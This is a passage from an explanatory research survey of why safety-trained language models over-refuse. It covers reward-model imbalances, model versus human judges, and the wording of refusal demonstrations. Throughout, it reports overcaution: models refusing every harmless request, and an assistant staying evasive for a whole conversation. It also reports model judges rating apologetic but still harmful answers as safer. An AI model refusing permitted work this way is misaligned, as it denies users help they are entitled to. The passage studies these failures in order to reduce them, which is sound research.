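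The reward model learned to score refusals of harmless requests almost as highly as helpful answers. Safety data made up only 1% of its training data, but that was enough to produce a model that refused everything. This could have happened even if the annotators judged every answer correctly, because their instructions called for diverse candidates without specifying how many harmless requests should have a refusal among them.

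To fix the problem, the researchers replaced one of the weaker answers to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. Over-refusals on OpenAI's test set fell from 100% to between 16% and 25%, depending on model size. The prompts and annotators were the same, and the drop was larger than any difference between human and model judges in the experiment. The human-labeled model in the comparison above includes this correction.

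Differences in the candidate responses could still explain part of the remaining gap. The corrected reward model learned to recognize bad refusals from a short list of stock phrases, whereas the grader scored whatever refusals the model in training produced.

### Why the comparison does not isolate the judge

Several other things changed along with the judge:

| | Human-labeled model | Model-graded model |
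|---|---|---|
| Route from judgment to reward | Ratings train a reward model | Grader scores each new answer directly |
| Ideal answers for SFT | Annotators copy or write them | A model generates them, and filters check them |
| Bad refusals of harmless requests | Mostly from a list of 50 | Whatever the model in training writes |
| Who classifies the prompts | Annotators | An automatic labeler |

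The last row matters because the two classifications did not fully agree. People agreed with 85% of the automatic labeler's harmless labels. The automatic labeler classified 2,855 training prompts as harmless and 2,537 as calling for a hard refusal, while the annotators put 2,679 in each category. Some prompts therefore had a different correct response in each version of the training.

Results for a medium-sized model help locate the gap. In the appendix table that reports them, the headings for safety and over-refusal appear to be swapped in most rows. As printed, the table shows the human-labeled model giving unsafe answers a quarter of the time and hardly ever over-refusing, which contradicts the paper's main results and its description of the same runs. The figures below use the corrected order. "Requested style" is the share of hard-refusal prompts that received an ideal refusal, and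 the apparent swap does not affect it.

| Medium-sized model | Without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | Requested style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideal answers, after SFT | 90.9% | 88.7% | 53.9% |
| Synthetic ideal answers, after SFT | 89.7% | 90.0% | 56.2% |
| Human labels, after reinforcement learning | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% |
| Model grader, after reinforcement learning | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
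| Human labels plus model grader | 96.2% | 91.7% | 83.5% |
| Model grader, large hand-set weights | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |

After SFT, the two versions over-refused at almost the same rate, so the source of the ideal answers made little difference at that point. During reinforcement learning, over-refusals rose from 11% to 25% with the human-labeled reward model and fell from 10% to 6% with the grader.

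Even in that stage, the judge was only one of several influences. The version in the last row of the table used the same grader and rules as the main model-graded version, but with large weights that the researchers had set by hand. Over-refusals doubled from 6% to 12%, and unsafe answers fell. A developer could mistake this change for a difference between human and model judges. Smaller graders also led to more over-refusals.

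Adding the grader's reward to the human-labeled reward model reduced over-refusals from 25% to 8%. Rule-based rewards are therefore useful for correcting an overcautious reward model, but this result does not show whether the caution came from the annotators.

A cleaner test would have people and the grader rate the same four answers to every prompt, then train two otherwise identical reward models, one on each set of ratings. Adding a second set of prompts would make this the two-by-two design described earlier.

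### Changing the mix of prompts

Mu and colleagues also varied the prompts while keeping the grader and rules the same. By default, reinforcement learning used equal numbers of harmless requests and requests that called for a hard refusal. Ratios that led to fewer unsafe answers also led to more over-refusals. Using more of the safety prompts overall made the model safer and slightly increased over-refusals, but the largest improvement was in the style of its refusals.

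The number of self-harm requests in the training data had a similar effect on style. At first there were only about a quarter as many of them as harmless requests, and the model handled soft refusals poorly. When the researchers raised the number to roughly match the harmless requests, the style improved and the other safety results did not get worse. The model had been trained on too few of these requests, but the problem could easily have been mistaken for a grader's failure to recognize empathy.

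These tests used only the model grader, so they don't show whether a reward model trained on human labels would respond the same way to these changes.

### Style and the habits of annotators

The abstract of *Rule Based Rewards* says that human data can lead to an undesirable style, such as being judgmental, if annotators lack precise instructions. In the experiment, the annotators had detailed instructions, and the medium-sized model trained on their labels used the requested style 93.8% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the model-graded version. The evaluation relied on the same propositions as the training reward, which gave the model-graded version an advantage. Some of the 17-point gap may come from unsafe answers, which count as style failures and which the model-graded version produced more often.

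Human labels did not guarantee this result. The share of refusals in the requested style fell to 1.2% when the researchers cut the human safety data to 518 answers, and it was 0% for a model trained on outdated safety data. The requested style evidently depended on having enough examples that followed the current policy, which human annotators could supply.

Annotators can still introduce habits that nobody asked for. In one of OpenAI's experiments, some annotators favored answers to self-harm requests that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other regions. A reward model trained on those rankings could teach a chat model to give the number to everyone. Adding more self-harm prompts would reinforce the habit if the same annotators judged the answers.

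The hotline number may not have come from these annotators, however. In one of the paper's examples, the helpful-only model also gave the number, although its preference data contained no unsafe requests. It may have learned the number in pretraining, in which case the annotators' choices could have preserved a behavior the model already had.

Refusal rate and refusal style are worth measuring separately. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* that pushing a model's activations in different refusal-related directions had similar effects on how often it refused but different effects on how it phrased its refusals.

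### Model judges like refusals more than users do

OpenAI's grader followed rules that penalized unnecessary refusals. A model judge without such rules may be more lenient toward them. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge 49,938 pairs of answers that Chatbot Arena visitors had already voted on. A trained classifier separated ethical refusals, which cite harm or legality, from technical ones, which cite a limitation such as no access to current news.

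The table shows how often each kind of answer won. The figure in brackets leaves out ties.

| Answer | Visitors | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% (52%) | 46% (51%) | 50% (52%) |
| Ethical refusal | 8% (14%) | 31% (38%) | 27% (32%) |
| Technical refusal | 16% (26%) | 27% (31%) | 24% (27%) |

The visitors declared far more ties than the models did, which exaggerates the difference in win rates. Without ties, the gap for technical refusals nearly disappears, but the model judges still prefer ethical refusals more than twice as often as the visitors do. After adjusting for the length of the answers and their similarity to the prompt, Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered an answer's chance of winning by 32 percentage points with visitors, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o.

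The visitors and the models judged the same pairs, but the visitors had written the prompts, so they had more reason than a third party to resent a refusal. The visitors also voted without detailed instructions, while the models followed a standard judging prompt.

Replacing the visitors with GPT-4o as judges would give ethical refusals about 600 more wins, which affects only 1.2% of the pairs. That could still matter, since a similarly small share of badly balanced data made OpenAI's first human-labeled model refuse everything. A judge's preference for refusals may also have contributed to Lee and colleagues' finding that model labels produced more harmless answers than human ones. GPT-5.1 may also favor refusals, since they explained part of its apparent preference for OpenAI's answers in the concept-discovery study.

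Some model judges respond to the wording of a refusal even when the answer goes on to comply. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, added an apology and a statement of refusal to the start of existing answers and asked 11 model judges which version was safer. The correct verdict was a tie, because any harmful content was still there. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic version over the original by a margin of 97 percentage points, and GPT-4o did so by 83 points. Command R Plus was almost unaffected, and Command R preferred the version without the apology by 49 points.

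The effect was smaller when the judges compared answers from two different models. Adding the apology to one model's answers raised that model's win rate by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and 1 point with Command R Plus, and lowered it by 8 points with Command R. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant did not show the altered answers to people, so it is unknown whether human judges would make the same mistake.

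### Why people dislike some refusals more than others

People also dislike refusals of prompts they didn't write. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to imagine having a benign or malicious reason for asking a question and then rate a prepared answer. Among the refusals, participants reacted worst to a flat "I can't answer that" and best to partial compliance, which gives general information but no usable details. The assigned motive had little effect on their ratings.

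The researchers also had five reward models and GPT-4o score the same kinds of answers. The models often ranked partial compliance last, and several ranked a flat refusal first when the user had a malicious motive. Preferring a flat refusal can be sensible then, because a user's satisfaction is a poor measure of an answer's safety. Participants were even happier when the chatbot complied fully with a malicious request. Part of the disagreement arises because participants rated their own experience, while the reward models scored overall quality.

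In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025), an earlier analysis of Chatbot Arena votes, Pasch found that users tolerated refusals more when the request was highly sensitive, such as one involving illegal content, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed the request. A preference dataset full of requests for edgy jokes would therefore train a model more strongly against refusing than one full of requests for criminal advice, even with the same judges.

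Votes on a comparison website may not reflect how people behave in ordinary use. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, searched real chat logs for near-identical prompts that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, and checked whether the user sent another message. Refusals reduced the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points in about half of the cases with precise estimates. The others showed no clear effect. Sending another message is an ambiguous sign of satisfaction, because some users were only retrying the refused request. Hidden differences between the closely matched prompts could also affect the estimates.

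### Constitutional AI and the evasive assistant

Human judges can also reward refusals. Anthropic's early assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) attributed this to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts.

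These crowdworkers and Chatbot Arena's visitors may differ because their tasks were different. In the red-teaming part of HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more harmful of two answers, and the developers then reversed the labels. A refusal is rarely the more harmful of the two, so it usually ends up as the preferred answer. Most of Chatbot Arena's visitors presumably wanted an answer that did what they asked.

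Constitutional AI replaced the human harmlessness labels with model labels but kept human labels for helpfulness. It had two stages:

1. A helpful-only assistant answered harmful prompts, criticized its answers according to written principles, and revised them. The researchers used the revised answers for SFT.
2. The resulting model wrote pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and a model judge chose between them according to a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices together with the human helpfulness labels, then used it for reinforcement learning.

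Crowdworkers judged the new assistant less harmful than the human-labeled one at a given level of helpfulness. It was also less evasive and explained its objections to harmful requests. The method was an important early demonstration that model labels could replace human ones for harmlessness, but it changed more than the source of the labels. The model judge followed different instructions from the crowdworkers, and the demonstrations and candidate answers were different too. Training on the revised answers could have made the assistant less evasive before the judge compared any answers.

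For the final evaluation, Bai and colleagues changed the rubric again, telling the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive answer when two were equally harmless. They note that this narrowed the gap in harmlessness scores between the assistant trained only to be helpful and the one trained with human harmlessness labels. Anthropic's crowdworkers thus marked down evasiveness, which they had rewarded under different instructions.

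### The wording of safety demonstrations

Demonstrations can cause over-refusal even when every refusal in them is appropriate. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) kept the prompts the same and changed only the wording of the answers. They trained four pretrained models on 1,024 ordinary demonstrations and 256 answers to harmful requests. Most of the original safety answers contained a stock refusal, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and an explanation of the harm. Kim and Kim used Llama 3.3 70B to edit these answers into several versions.

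The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B answered requests after training on each version. XSTest and OKTest contain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and MaliciousInstruct contains harmful requests.

| Safety answers in training | XSTest | OKTest | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then explanation | 39% | 41% | 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 44% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then explanation | 44% | 46% | 4% |
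| One of 15 different refusals, then explanation | 55% | 55% | 2% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 60% | 6% |

Removing the stock refusal raised the model's answer rate on harmless XSTest requests by 32 percentage points. Mistral 7B's rate rose by 26 points, from 49% to 75%. Both models also answered slightly more of the harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct, but they did about as well as before on tests designed to trick them into giving harmful answers.

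A friendly greeting that contained no refusal was almost as damaging as the stock refusal. Repeating the same opening, whatever it said, seems to have encouraged the model to associate it with alarming words in the request. Varying the refusals helped, but not as much as leaving them out. Explanations that named the specific danger worked better than general ones, and the Llama model trained with the specific explanations answered 80% of the XSTest requests.

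Kim and Kim did not compare human and model writers, since the same model edited every version, but their results suggest that such a comparison should control for how often refusals open the same way. A single model may repeat one opening across thousands of refusals, while contractors might vary their wording unless a style guide requires uniformity. If the model-written set then caused more over-refusals, the repeated opening could be responsible, and contractors using a strict template might produce the same result.

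OpenAI's policy was a template of this kind, requiring every hard refusal to be a short apology without further explanation. The medium-sized human-labeled model followed it more consistently than the model-graded one and also over-refused more. The required style may have contributed to the over-refusals, but its effect could be much weaker in OpenAI's training, which used far more data and added reinforcement learning.

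Kim and Kim also tried adding the stock refusal only to training answers where the request contained a particular word, about 51 of the 256. They tested "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot" separately. Each time, the trained model answered fewer harmless requests containing that word than a model trained on explanations alone, with drops of 6 to 24 points. The largest drop was for "money", but only 6 points of it were specific to the word, because models trained with the refusal attached to any of the other four words also answered 18 points fewer money requests. The individual drops are imprecise, with 50 test requests per word, but all five were in the same direction. The same stock refusal therefore affected different harmless requests depending on which harmful ones it had accompanied in training.
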